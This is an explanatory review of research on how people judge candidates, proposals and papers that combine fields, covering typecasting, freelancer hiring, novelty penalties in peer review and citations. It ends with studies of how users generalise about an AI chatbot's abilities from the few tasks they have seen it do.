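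Chernev thinks people believe that the options in a set are about equally good overall, so an advantage in one respect must come with a disadvantage in another. If so, telling people about a real disadvantage should remove the need to imagine one. In a second experiment, with 74 students, the all-in-one product's average rating on the first quality was 5.99 when all three products cost the same and 6.89 when it cost more than the others. The share of students who chose it rose from 54 to 74 per cent. People's tendency to take a high price as a sign of quality can't fully explain this, because a higher price raised the ratings of the specialist products only about half as much.

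### Which assumption people make

Whether people are comparing targets seems to matter most. *Compensation between warmth and competence* (2010), a review of this research, reports that the compensation effect appears when people compare two targets. According to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, people tend to think an individual they see as warm is also competent, but they tend to see trade-offs between the two traits when judging social groups. Yzerbyt (2018) reports that warmth and competence are generally unrelated, and that the negative relation tends to emerge when people consider particular pairs of groups that interact.

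Whether people compensate also depends on which qualities they are judging. *Direct and Indirect Dimensional Compensation* describes research where French people and Belgians agreed that the French were more competent and the Belgians warmer. When researchers added a third quality, such as healthiness, they found halo instead. It is hard to explain all compensation by a general belief that things even out, since that belief should apply to health too.

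In *Compensation in intergroup relations*, Cambon, Yzerbyt and Yakimova found that compensation was more likely when two groups had unequal status but saw their relationship as cooperative. They suggest that members of the higher-status group compensate to avoid seeming prejudiced. The French and Belgians also compensated more than Swiss observers did, which fits the idea that some of these ratings are meant to be tactful.

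Employers are sometimes right to expect a trade-off between abilities. If a shortlist was chosen by combined score in math and writing, an employer comparing two people on it should expect the better mathematician to be the worse writer. The employer would be wrong to expect this when reading unsorted applications.

It is less clear how often people compensate when they rate job candidates. The hiring study *Too old to telework* found a strong positive correlation between ratings of warmth and competence, and says this fits halo better than compensation. But the ratings can correlate positively even if every rater sees a trade-off between candidates, because generous raters give high marks for both qualities and harsh raters give low marks for both. Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt note in *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception* that researchers have found both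 patterns. On this evidence, an interviewer who meets U alone will probably assume that U's other abilities are good, while one who compares U with F may assume that U is weaker at something other than mathematics. None of these experiments used a pair of abilities like mathematics and writing, so that prediction remains untested.

### Stories about surprising combinations

Beliefs about pairs of traits help little when someone belongs to two categories that rarely overlap. *Judging Compound Social Categories* (Groom, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1990 study in which Kunda, Miller and Claire asked people what they would expect of such a person. The more surprising the combination, the more often people explained how it had come about. Harvard-educated lawyers needed less explanation than a Harvard-educated carpenter, who people thought might have dropped out of college, become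 disillusioned with business, or wanted to build very fine furniture. They credited blind marathon runners with great courage. Surprising combinations also prompted more emergent attributes, which are traits that people mention for the combination but for neither of its parts.

Hastie, Schroeder and Weber (1990), in *Creating complex social conjunction categories from simple categories*, found emergent attributes in ratings too. Students rated typical members of single categories and of combinations on 15 scales, such as warm to cold. A combination's rating counted as emergent if it fell outside the range between the ratings of its two parts. For example, a student might rate a feminist bank teller as more ambitious than either feminists or bank tellers. Hampton (1996), in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts*, reports that 33 per cent of ratings were emergent for surprising combinations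 and 23 per cent for ordinary ones.

Some of those ratings must be noise, because a student who rates three things carelessly will often put the third outside the range of the other two. This should happen more with ordinary combinations, because their parts are similar and the range between them is narrow. The difference between 33 and 23 per cent therefore probably understates the effect of surprise.

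A later experiment found a difference in the same direction. Hutter and Wood (2014), in *Applying individuation to conflicting social categories*, gave 82 students two minutes to list the traits of a female bricklayer, a male nurse, a male bricklayer or a female nurse. The students listed an average of 1.48 emergent traits for the surprising pairings and 0.82 for the ordinary ones. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) in an analysis that also took into account how far each student saw the person as an individual. Students were more likely to see people in surprising pairings as individuals, so the analysis may have removed part of the effect being tested, and the result is not quite a failed replication. Even for surprising pairings, about four fifths of the traits came from the gender or the occupation alone.

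People invent more attributes for combined categories of people than for combined categories of things. Hampton asked participants about everyday combinations such as pets that are also birds. They considered 37 attributes unimportant for both parts, and only 3 of those important for the combination regardless of which part he named first. One of the 3 was living in a cage, which people know from actual pet birds and don't have to imagine. For clashing social categories, such as an Oxford graduate who works in a factory, participants judged 63 attributes false of both parts but 22 of those true of the combination.

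Of the 22 invented traits, 18 were negative. Hampton and his colleagues had asked these participants to take the point of view of one of the two groups. Those who took the Oxford graduate's side suggested that the factory worker was lazy, disaffected or mentally ill, while those who took the factory worker's side put the combination down to failure. The participants were only pretending to belong to these groups, so they may have exaggerated the hostility. In a second experiment, with combinations such as a car mechanic who reads romantic fiction, the invented traits were mostly negative for men, though overwhelmingly positive for women.

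People may not do the same with a set of test scores. In a 1990 study that Hampton reviews, Hampson gave people pairs of clashing traits, such as thorough and haphazard, and asked how someone with both would behave. They dropped some of the behaviour they expected from one trait or the other, but produced no emergent behaviour. Hampton tentatively suggests that people see traits as causes, so they invent traits to explain an odd career but don't invent behaviour to explain odd traits. If he is right, people may speculate more about U when they read "a gifted mathematician who failed the writing exam" than when they see the scores +2 and −1.

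### Judging from one remembered person

Raters who have met one or two people with an unusual combination may draw on their memory of those people rather than invent what they have not seen. Groom and colleagues asked 54 students to rate either male or female elementary schoolteachers in general on five traits, and then to rate a particular one they remembered. They excluded four students who could not remember one. The students knew plenty of female teachers but only a few male ones. Ratings of the group and the individual differed less for male teachers (1.11 points on a ten-point scale) than for female teachers (1.82). Of those who rated male teachers, 80 per cent said they had been thinking of the same person both times, compared with 16 per cent for female teachers. A further experiment ruled out the explanation that being male seems to clash with teaching young children.

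One member of a group is a poor basis for judging the others. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1, a rater who guesses the group's average for a new member has a typical error of 1, while a rater who copies the score of one randomly remembered member has a typical error of 1.41. If an employer once hired a mathematician who wrote badly and missed every deadline, the employer may expect U to miss deadlines too, although neither of U's scores is evidence of that.

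### Rules and remembered cases

Experience does allow people to judge some combinations they have never seen. Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003), in *The Additive Judge*, tested when this works by teaching 80 students to judge how poisonous imaginary bugs were. The bugs differed in four features, such as short or long legs, which made 16 combinations. For half the students, the amount of poison in parts per million was

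50 + 4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄

where each C is 1 if the bug has the more poisonous version of that feature and 0 if it doesn't. For the other half, the features multiplied each other's effects. The strongest one multiplied the amount of poison above 51 by about 55, and the weakest by about 2.7. Most of these bugs had barely more than 51 parts per million, but the one with all four features had nearly 73. The researchers also added some random variation to the figures in both groups.

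In training, students saw 11 of the 16 bugs 20 times each and learned the correct answer after every guess. The researchers held back the other five until the test, including the bug with all four poisonous features and the bug with none.

A student's guesses about these held-back bugs show which of two methods the student is using. One is to learn a rule for each feature, such as "long legs add 4", and add up the effects. A student who does this can work out that the bug with all four features must be the most poisonous, even without having seen it. The other is to remember individual bugs and average their poison levels, giving more weight to the bugs most like the new one. The guess this produces can never be higher than the highest poison level the student remembers.

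Suppose a remembered bug counts for only a tenth as much for each feature on which it differs from the bug being judged. Under the additive formula, the bug with all four features has 60 parts per million, and the most poisonous bug in training has 59. A student who relies on memory would estimate about 57.3 for the unseen bug and about 58.3 for the familiar one, so the more poisonous bug would seem safer.

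The students who had learned the additive task judged the new bugs about as well as the old ones. Those who had learned the multiplicative task rated the bug with nearly 73 parts per million below the one with 59, as the memory model predicts. The instructions had given a range of 50 to 60, which may have discouraged guesses in the 70s but doesn't explain why the students ranked the two bugs in the wrong order. The other judgements fit the same account. In the multiplicative task, the memory model explained 91 per cent of the variation in average judgements and the additive rule explained 49 per cent. In the additive task, the rule explained 95 per cent, but the memory model explained 90, so the new bugs are better evidence there.

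Karlsson and colleagues conclude that people can consciously learn and apply rules only when the features' effects add together, and otherwise rely on memory. That may be too strong, because later experiments have not always found the switch to memory, and describing the features in words instead of numbers can help people learn tasks that aren't additive.

The additive task is like a job in which mathematics and writing contribute independently to performance. An employer who has learned roughly how much each contributes can rate U without having met anyone similar. In a job where the value of one ability depends on another, the employer is more likely to rely on remembered employees. Most of those who resemble U in mathematics will have written well, and most of those who resemble U in writing will have been mediocre at mathematics. A rating that blends these employees' performance is a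 poor guide to U's, and it can't be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. The students also saw the correct answer after each of their 220 training guesses, which is far more feedback than an employer gets.

A rule that people use to judge new combinations of abilities may not hold for those combinations. For example, a manager who has known only financial advisers with good judgement may have learned that persuasive advisers do more for their clients. The manager will then expect a persuasive adviser with poor judgement to do well too, and won't remember any adviser who suggests otherwise.

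## How employers and reviewers rate people and proposals that combine fields

Employers usually have a list of a candidate's past jobs, and rarely a score for each ability. Someone who has worked in several fields probably has more even abilities than someone who has stayed in one, but the list doesn't show how strong those abilities are. The person may be good at everything, or may have failed at one thing after another. Sociologists have mostly used records of real hiring to study how employers deal with this uncertainty.

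### Typecasting in Hollywood

*Robust Identities or Non-Entities?* (Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues, 2002) describes hiring as a choice in two stages. Employers first decide which candidates belong to the category they want, such as comic actors, and then compare only those candidates. A candidate has to resemble others in the category to be considered, and then stand out from them to be chosen. Candidate U would easily get onto a list of mathematicians. F, who is only a bit above average at both mathematics and writing, might not get onto any list, and so might be rejected before anyone compared the two.

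The researchers expect this sorting to matter most where skill is hard to judge and credentials are uninformative. The categories must also seem to require different skills, but not so different that nobody could have both. Film acting meets these conditions.

The researchers checked which of 32,141 actors with credits in films from 1992 to 1994 appeared in another film in the next three years. To measure how far an actor had concentrated on one genre, they reassigned actors to films at random 1,000 times and counted how often chance alone gave the actor as many films in that genre. The score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more concentration. An actor with two films, both action, scored 0.71, while one with seven films, all action, scored nearly 1.

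Beginners, meaning actors with no film before 1992, had an estimated 16.4 per cent chance of working again if this score was at the average of 0.41, and a 21.3 per cent chance if it was 0.90. For veterans, the estimated chance fell from 38.4 to 33.5 per cent between the same two scores. These estimates control for the number of films an actor had made, how prominent the roles were and how much money the films took.

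A varied record seems to be better evidence of versatility in a veteran than in a beginner. Suppose that 20 out of 100 beginning actors with varied records are versatile, and the other 80 aren't much good at anything. If 90 per cent of the versatile actors and 30 per cent of the others get through each of two rounds of casting, about 16 versatile actors and 7 others remain. A casting director who assumes that actors with varied records aren't versatile would be right about 80 of the 100 beginners, but only 7 of the 23 who remain.

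Typecasting brings actors more work but less variety. When an actor's score for action films rose from 0.12, the average, to 0.90, the estimated chance of getting mainly action work rose from 5.3 to 22.7 per cent. The estimated chance of getting other work fell from 17.4 to 11.8 per cent.

Employers' preference for specialists was weaker for veteran actors. If employers preferred specialists simply because they had more training in their genre, the preference should have been stronger for veterans, who have had more time to train. The pattern also remained after Zuckerman and colleagues allowed for how often actors worked with the same directors, which is evidence against the idea that it comes from specialists' friendships with a few directors.

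They also interviewed casting directors. One said that "we're all guilty of, you know, playing the typecasting part". Another had pushed repeatedly for an actress who now wins awards almost every year, but she lost the part because the film-makers didn't believe her in it.

*Typecasting and Generalism in Firm and Market* (Zuckerman, 2005) found that typecasting restricted actors about as much under the old Hollywood studio system, in which they worked for one firm, as in modern Hollywood. Typecasting therefore does not depend on short contracts between strangers.

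### Freelancers who change fields

Elance was a website where freelancers bid for jobs such as web design, translation and legal work. *Dilettante or Renaissance Person?* (2014), by the business-school researcher Ming Leung, used its records to study the order in which they had done different kinds of work.

Leung treated two kinds of job as similar if they often appeared together in freelancers' work histories. He then averaged the distance between consecutive jobs in each freelancer's history. Cornerstone OnDemand, a company that sells personnel software, illustrates this in its account of the study by contrasting a short move, from 3D graphics to animation, with a long one, from 3D graphics to tax planning.

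Two people who have done the same jobs in a different order can get very different scores on this measure. Suppose the distance is 0.1 between graphics and animation, 0.1 between tax planning and bookkeeping, and 0.9 between either art job and either finance job. A freelancer who does the four jobs in that order averages 0.37 between consecutive jobs, while one who alternates between art and finance averages 0.9.

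The chance of winning a job rose with the score up to 0.18 and then fell. The average score was 0.41, more than twice the score with the highest chance. According to Newswise (2014), Leung explains the initial rise by saying that small steps show commitment, which matters to employers who will never meet the person they hire. On this account, someone who repeats the same job shows less commitment than someone who is visibly building a career.

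Large jumps hurt freelancers less when the job was simple, when they had a long history on the site, or when they had already been in contact with the employer. Employers probably have less to lose on a simple job, and they know more about a freelancer who has a long history or has already been in contact. This fits the idea that employers rely on the pattern of someone's career when they lack better information.

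A weakness of Leung's measure is that it depends partly on whom employers hired in the past. If employers never gave tax work to animators, few freelancers would have done both, and the two jobs would look far apart even if they needed similar skills.

Leung and Ng (2014), in *An idiosyncrasy credit or a generalist discount?*, avoided this problem by treating two of Elance's 168 job categories as close if employers' advertisements in them used similar words. They could then separate breadth from relevance, which earlier research had mixed together. Breadth was the average distance between a freelancer's last four jobs, and relevance was how close those four jobs, taken together, were to the job on offer.

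Leung and Ng analysed 173,793 bids by freelancers for 41,929 jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in the relevance of a freelancer's experience to the job raised the chance of winning by about 3.4 per cent, and the same increase in breadth of experience lowered it by about 0.9 per cent. But when they put both measures in the same model, the effect of breadth disappeared. On average, then, freelancers with broad experience won less often because their experience was less relevant, not because employers penalised breadth itself.

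Freelancers varied widely around the average. The next table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in relevance, or in star ratings from past clients, raised the chance of winning.

| Freelancer's last four jobs | More relevant experience | Better client ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar (breadth two standard deviations below average) | about 2% | about 4% |
| Very different (two standard deviations above average) | about 6% | about 6% |

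Freelancers on Elance with a wide range of skills had an advantage if their experience was clearly relevant to the job and a disadvantage if it wasn't. Leung and Ng suggest that employers first check that someone can do the job and only then value what else the person can do. About half of Elance's employers wanted someone for repeated jobs, so other skills might be useful later.

Few people can get the full benefit, because four very different jobs cannot all be similar to a fifth job. Leung and Ng found hardly any freelancers whose past work was both very broad and very relevant. They also excluded anyone with fewer than four past jobs on the site, so their results do not cover beginners, the group that a varied record hurt in Hollywood.

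### When specialists do worse

*The Specialist Discount* (Merluzzi and Phillips, 2014) found a penalty for specializing among students who graduated with a Master of Business Administration degree (MBA) from a leading American business school in 2008 or 2009. In an interview with Torres, Merluzzi gave the example of a specialist who had worked at an investment bank, concentrated on finance at business school and spent the summer as an intern at another investment bank. A generalist might have worked in advertising, concentrated on finance and interned at a consulting firm.

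Miester reports in *For MBAs, it pays to be well-rounded* that graduates in similar jobs got similar basic salaries, but specialists got smaller starting bonuses and were less likely to receive several offers. In the 2014 draft of Merluzzi and Phillips's study, specialists in investment banking were less than half as likely to get more than one offer, and their bonuses were over $20,000 smaller. They later changed how they measured focus and reported that the results still held. Merluzzi told Torres that the bonus gap reached $48,000 in some cases.

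The draft names three conditions under which employers should value specialists less.

- Employers can already tell who is competent. The business school had selected its students carefully, and recruiters then interviewed them repeatedly, with ten or more interviews in the last round alone. Further proof that a student could do banking added little. In the same way, as Merluzzi and Phillips point out, no producer needs to read Vin Diesel's résumé to find out whether he can act in an action film.
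- Candidates have chosen their own experience. A student who has learned both banking and consulting has taken on extra work, which an employer can treat as a sign of ability.
- Specialists are common. If most applicants have the same focused résumé, an employer who loses one can easily hire another.

However, Tulane University's *It pays to be well rounded* (2015) reports Merluzzi's view that a focused résumé can help when employers know little about a candidate's abilities or when specialists are rare. The three hiring studies are therefore more consistent than they appear from their headlines. Breadth hurts unknown actors and freelancers with irrelevant experience, but helps people who have already shown in some other way that they can do the job.

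But a bigger bonus doesn't prove that a bank thinks someone is more able, because a graduate who could also go into consulting may need more persuading. Selection is also a problem because the study compares only people who entered banking. Those without a banking background had to impress the banks in some other way, perhaps one the researchers couldn't measure, just as the weaker writers on a shortlist tend to be the better mathematicians. And 2008 and 2009 were the years of the financial crisis, when a career spent entirely in banking may have looked less attractive than usual.

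### Proposals that combine ideas

Research funders face a similar problem when they assess a plan that draws on several fields. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues describe an experiment they built into a real competition at an American medical school. The school had asked for research ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces the body's hormones. The best 12 ideas would each win $2,500 and shape a second competition with $1 million in grants.

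The competition attracted 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, only some of whom worked on these diseases, and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who the author or the other evaluators were.

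A librarian labelled each proposal's topics with terms from the standard vocabulary that medical libraries use to index articles, with about 12 terms per proposal on average. The researchers compared these terms with those on each evaluator's publications to measure the distance between the evaluator's work and the proposal.

The researchers measured novelty by listing every pair of terms in a proposal and calculating the share of pairs whose terms had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs. A proposal can count as novel even if every term in it is familiar, because the measure depends on how the terms are combined.

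**Distance from the evaluator's own field.** Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. The most distant evaluators gave scores about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones, after the researchers adjusted for each evaluator's strictness and how good each proposal seemed overall. Because assignment was random, closeness itself caused the difference.

Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws in proposals close to their own field. They found little sign that evaluators were protecting themselves from rivals. If they had been, the harshness should have been concentrated on the closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also novel, but it changed steadily with distance and did not depend on novelty. They mention a study by Danielle Li that points the other way, in which committees at the National Institutes of Health favoured applicants who had cited the committees'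 members. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together.

This result should slightly raise the scores of proposals that combine fields. Suppose an expert's distance from a proposal wholly in their own field is at the 10th percentile, and their distance from a proposal that mixes their field with another is at the 50th. Other things being equal, the expert would score the mixed proposal about 0.3 points higher.

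The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones in the researchers' main estimate. But proposals with a little novelty tended to score higher, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth.

The evidence on novelty is much weaker than the evidence on distance. Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so the researchers compared different proposals and adjusted for their topics, length, authors' publications and other features. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. With about 14 evaluators per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals, of which perhaps ten would be in the most novel fifth.

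The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the most novel proposals scored only 0.25 points lower than the least novel, a gap that could be due to chance. Further adjustments tended to make the penalty larger, which Boudreau and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't come from a hidden flaw in the novel proposals. But an estimate that grows tenfold when researchers adjust for many features of about 49 proposals is fragile, so the result on novelty should be treated as tentative.

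The study also did not follow the proposals to see what came of them. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out that very novel ideas really lead to worse results on average.

### Papers that combine distant journals

In *A Cautionary Tale in the Quest for Novelty*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) counted, over 14 years, the citations to research articles from 2001 in all disciplines. They report 1,056,936 articles, while *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), NBER's summary of the same research, reports 773,311.

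Wang and colleagues scored papers for citing pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight for pairs from distant fields. Only 11 per cent of papers cited any new pair. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent of its field. To illustrate this general kind of work, NBER gives the example of Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who turned to biology in the 1950s and worked on cloning cells.

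Highly novel papers started slowly. In the first three years they were less likely than comparable papers to be among the most cited 1 per cent of their field and year. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and over 14 years their odds were 40 per cent higher. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show any advantage. The highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an impact factor about 18 per cent lower. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of recent citations to its articles.)

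Novel papers were more likely to be highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. A panel from one discipline might therefore miss much of a paper's eventual influence, even if it correctly judged what its own members would find useful.

An increase of 40 per cent in the odds is a small absolute change. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary papers reach the top 1 per cent, about 14 in 1,000 highly novel ones do. Citations also measure attention, which is not the same as quality. A paper that connects two fields has two audiences, so it may collect more citations without being any better.

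### Are the low ratings mistakes?

A low rating of someone who combines fields is a mistake only if the person later does better than the rating implied. Most of this research cannot show whether this happened, because the studies of actors, freelancers and MBA graduates examine who got work and what employers offered them, but not how well they then did the work.

Leung and Ng found no clear relationship between a freelancer's breadth and the star ratings that clients left after past jobs. If employers had demanded more of broad freelancers than of narrow ones, the broad freelancers they hired should have earned better ratings. This suggests that there was no unfair penalty, but the evidence is weak because it covers only people who won jobs, and a client's general impression can affect a star rating.

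Wang and colleagues come closest to a real test. Journals' choices and early citations, which are both judgements of a paper, understated highly novel papers' chances of becoming big hits. But this doesn't show that the journals undervalued the average novel paper, because citations to highly novel papers also varied more, and more variation can produce more big hits even when the average is the same. If success followed a bell curve and novel papers had the same average as others but a standard deviation only 6 per cent larger, about 14 in 1,000 of them would pass a threshold that 10 in 1,000 ordinary papers pass.

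Even where ratings are lower, employers and reviewers may have good reasons.

Someone who splits their work between two fields leaves less evidence of their ability in each. Suppose one freelancer has done four web-design jobs and another has done two web-design jobs and two translations. Each job scored +1, where 0 is average, and chance affects the result of a single job as much as real differences in ability do. The best estimate of the first freelancer's web-design ability is 0.8. The best estimate for the second is 0.67 if the two abilities are unrelated, and 0.76 if they correlate at 0.6, because the translations are then also evidence about web design. An employer who wants a web designer is right to prefer the first freelancer, but only slightly.

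This explanation fits the Elance data badly. With less evidence, the best estimate stays closer to the average, which lowers it for people with good records and raises it for people with bad ones. If all eight jobs had gone badly, with an average of −1, the second freelancer would have had the better estimate. Breadth should therefore hurt people with high client ratings and help people with low ones, but Leung and Ng found the reverse. Thin evidence may still affect ratings, but some other effect must outweigh it.

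**Divided effort.** Someone who spends five years on each of two skills gets half as much practice at each as a specialist who spends ten years on one. If skill grows with the square root of practice time, they will reach about 71 per cent of a specialist's level in each. The specialist is therefore better for a job that needs only one of the skills, but if a job needs both, who is better depends on how much each skill matters. Leung and Ng's finding that relevance accounts for the average penalty on breadth fits this explanation well. The evidence from Hollywood fits it less well, because the advantage of specialists disappeared among the actors who had had the most time to practise.

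An employer filling one post may reasonably avoid a risky candidate, who could turn out brilliant or useless. A funder with many grants has less reason to avoid risk. If each of 100 independent, ordinary projects has a 1 per cent chance of a big hit, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If each has a 1.4 per cent chance, as highly novel papers do, that chance rises to 76 per cent. A reviewer who scores each proposal as if it were the funder's only grant will mark down risky combinations that would improve the whole set.

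Funders could test more directly whether their reviewers underrate proposals that combine fields by comparing proposals that got the same score. If, among proposals that scored 6, those that combined fields later did better than the rest, reviewers had underrated them. Comparing only funded proposals would miss the ones that reviewers underrated most, so the funder would have to support a few low-scoring proposals at random. It would also have to decide in advance whether to measure the average result or the number of big successes, and then wait perhaps ten years, since moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show any advantage.

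## What people infer about an AI system from the tasks they have seen it do

Users of an AI system have usually seen it do only a few tasks, and have to guess how well it will do others. For example, a manager who has read a good contract drafted by a chatbot must decide whether to trust it with the accounts. Most people make such guesses using rules they learned from judging other people. These rules can mislead even a user who rated every answer accurately, without any halo effect, because the mistake comes from generalizing to tasks they haven't seen it do.

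### The ability model

The ability model in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives each person one level of ability in a subject and each task one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Examiners score most modern standardised tests with models of this kind.

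Suppose half the candidates for a job are strong at mathematics and half are weak. Strong candidates solve 98 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while weak candidates solve 80 and 10 per cent. The table shows what an interviewer should conclude.

| What the interviewer has seen | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% |
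| Success on a hard problem | 86% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% |
| Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one | 38% |

A candidate who solves the hard problem but fails the easy one looks worse than a candidate the interviewer has never tested. This judgement is sensible with people, and fewer than 2 per cent of these candidates would get both results anyway.

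Human projection means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI system too. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ is 0 for someone who does not project at all and 1 for someone who projects completely. Suppose an AI system solves 82 per cent of problems, whether people find them easy or hard. It will then solve a hard problem and fail an easy one about 15 per cent of the time. An interviewer who projects will treat this ordinary result as a sign of weakness.

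### Predictions about 414 mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux tested for projection with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults, recruited online, who got a problem wrong. They also gave each problem once to an August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Human difficulty explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in its results.

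Another 911 people then predicted how likely ChatGPT was to have solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups first tried each problem themselves, and they earned money for accurate predictions. Neither group knew about the other, so nothing prompted them to compare AI with people.

For every 10 more people in 100 who got a problem wrong, participants' predictions of success fell by about 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3 for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 65 per cent of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80 per cent was close to its actual overall performance, but they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

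Predictions for ChatGPT may have fallen less with difficulty than predictions for humans because people only half believed that human difficulty applied to it. Dreyfuss and Raux offer another explanation, that people thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics and so would not find even hard problems very hard. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-takers, predictions for humans fell with difficulty about as slowly as the predictions for ChatGPT.

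Participants also learned from examples as the ability model predicts. Each one predicted ChatGPT's result on a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. The researchers estimated that seeing it solve one of the hardest problems raised the prediction about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. They estimated that seeing it fail an easy problem lowered the prediction about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. For this version of ChatGPT, the difficulty of the example should not have affected the predictions.

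### Why people use AI for everything or for nothing

Projection also affects which tasks people give to an AI. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best plan is to give the AI only the hard problems.

Suppose an employer who projects completely and knows how well people do starts by giving the AI only the hard problems. The AI does far better than people, so the employer concludes that it has more ability. In the ability model, this means it must also be better at the easy problems. Under the logistic curve that many test-makers use, the employer would expect the AI to solve about 96 per cent of the easy problems, and so hands those over as well.

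The AI then solves only 66 per cent of the easy problems. The employer lowers the estimate of its ability, but must explain both results with a single number. The best-fitting number implies that the AI solves about 90 per cent of easy problems and 42 per cent of hard ones. Both figures are still above the human rates, so the employer attributes the poor results to bad luck and keeps using the AI for everything.

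An employer who begins with the easy problems makes the opposite mistake. The AI does worse than people on these, so the employer infers that it has less ability, expects it to solve only about 14 per cent of the hard problems, and stops using it altogether.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result. In their analysis, a choice is stable if it seems best given a person's beliefs and those beliefs explain its results as well as the ability model allows. Under complete projection, using AI for just one of the two kinds of task is never stable. Using it for neither is always stable, because someone who never tries it sees nothing that would correct a low opinion of it. Using it for both is stable if its combined results on the two kinds of task are good enough compared with people's.

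The researchers reasoned that people would project less onto an AI that seemed less human. Some participants therefore met "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others met a "black box", which the researchers described without reference to a person. Every participant assigned 60 problems, half easy and half hard, either to a person or to the AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Participants then chose who would do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones.

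Of the 59 people who met Morgan, 34 per cent handed everything over to it, compared with 15 per cent of the 58 who met the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55 per cent with Morgan and 73 per cent with the black box. People expected less of the black box from the start, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers allowed for this.

This evidence for the theory is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Most participants made the choice that is unstable under the theory, even with Morgan, so few can have been projecting completely by the end. Chance also explains some of the over-adoption. A person with no preconceptions who split the 30 easy problems evenly would see the AI do at least as well as people about 30 per cent of the time. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box reduced over-adoption but did not lead more people to make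 the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think these participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the later sample which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level.

Over-adoption also hurt performance only a little. On average, the best plan would solve 14.4 of the last 20 problems, using the AI for everything would solve 13.2, and using only people would solve 10.1.

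### Mistakes that a person would not make

Wrong answers differ in how human they seem as well as in how hard they are to avoid. Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, to study how people react to strange mistakes. Dewey matches questions to answers that staff have checked, so its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question.

The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which users had asked the same thing. The answers in each pair were equally useless, but one was much stranger than the other. For example, a user who asked which car seat to buy might learn where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Other parents had rated how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the question in each way.

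In one experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw a chatbot give three good answers and then two useless ones. The useless answers were stranger for some participants, whose confidence in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80 per cent more than the others'. At the end, 39 per cent of this group asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3 per cent of this group had used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 per cent of the others, but those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

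Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents read too much into the strange answers. Dewey always shows the answer that matches best by its own measure of similarity, which differs from a human one, and users found most of its answers very useful. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether a chatbot that makes strange mistakes also makes more mistakes overall. Strange mistakes may even be safer, because any parent will notice that advice on baby food does not answer a question about car seats.

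### How far an impression spreads

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), suggests that people are cautious about generalising between subjects. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to tracking the positions of football players. Each participant predicted whether an unnamed AI system would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the prediction.

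For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's prediction about the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would, and used more of those. The language model's estimates suggest that wrong answers have more influence than right ones, with an average chance of a changed prediction across random pairs of 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. People connected questions that seemed related, such as chemistry and metabolism, but did not take an answer about a television comedy as evidence about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux say this fits the ability model if people think ability in mathematics is closely related to ability in physics and less so to ability in literature.

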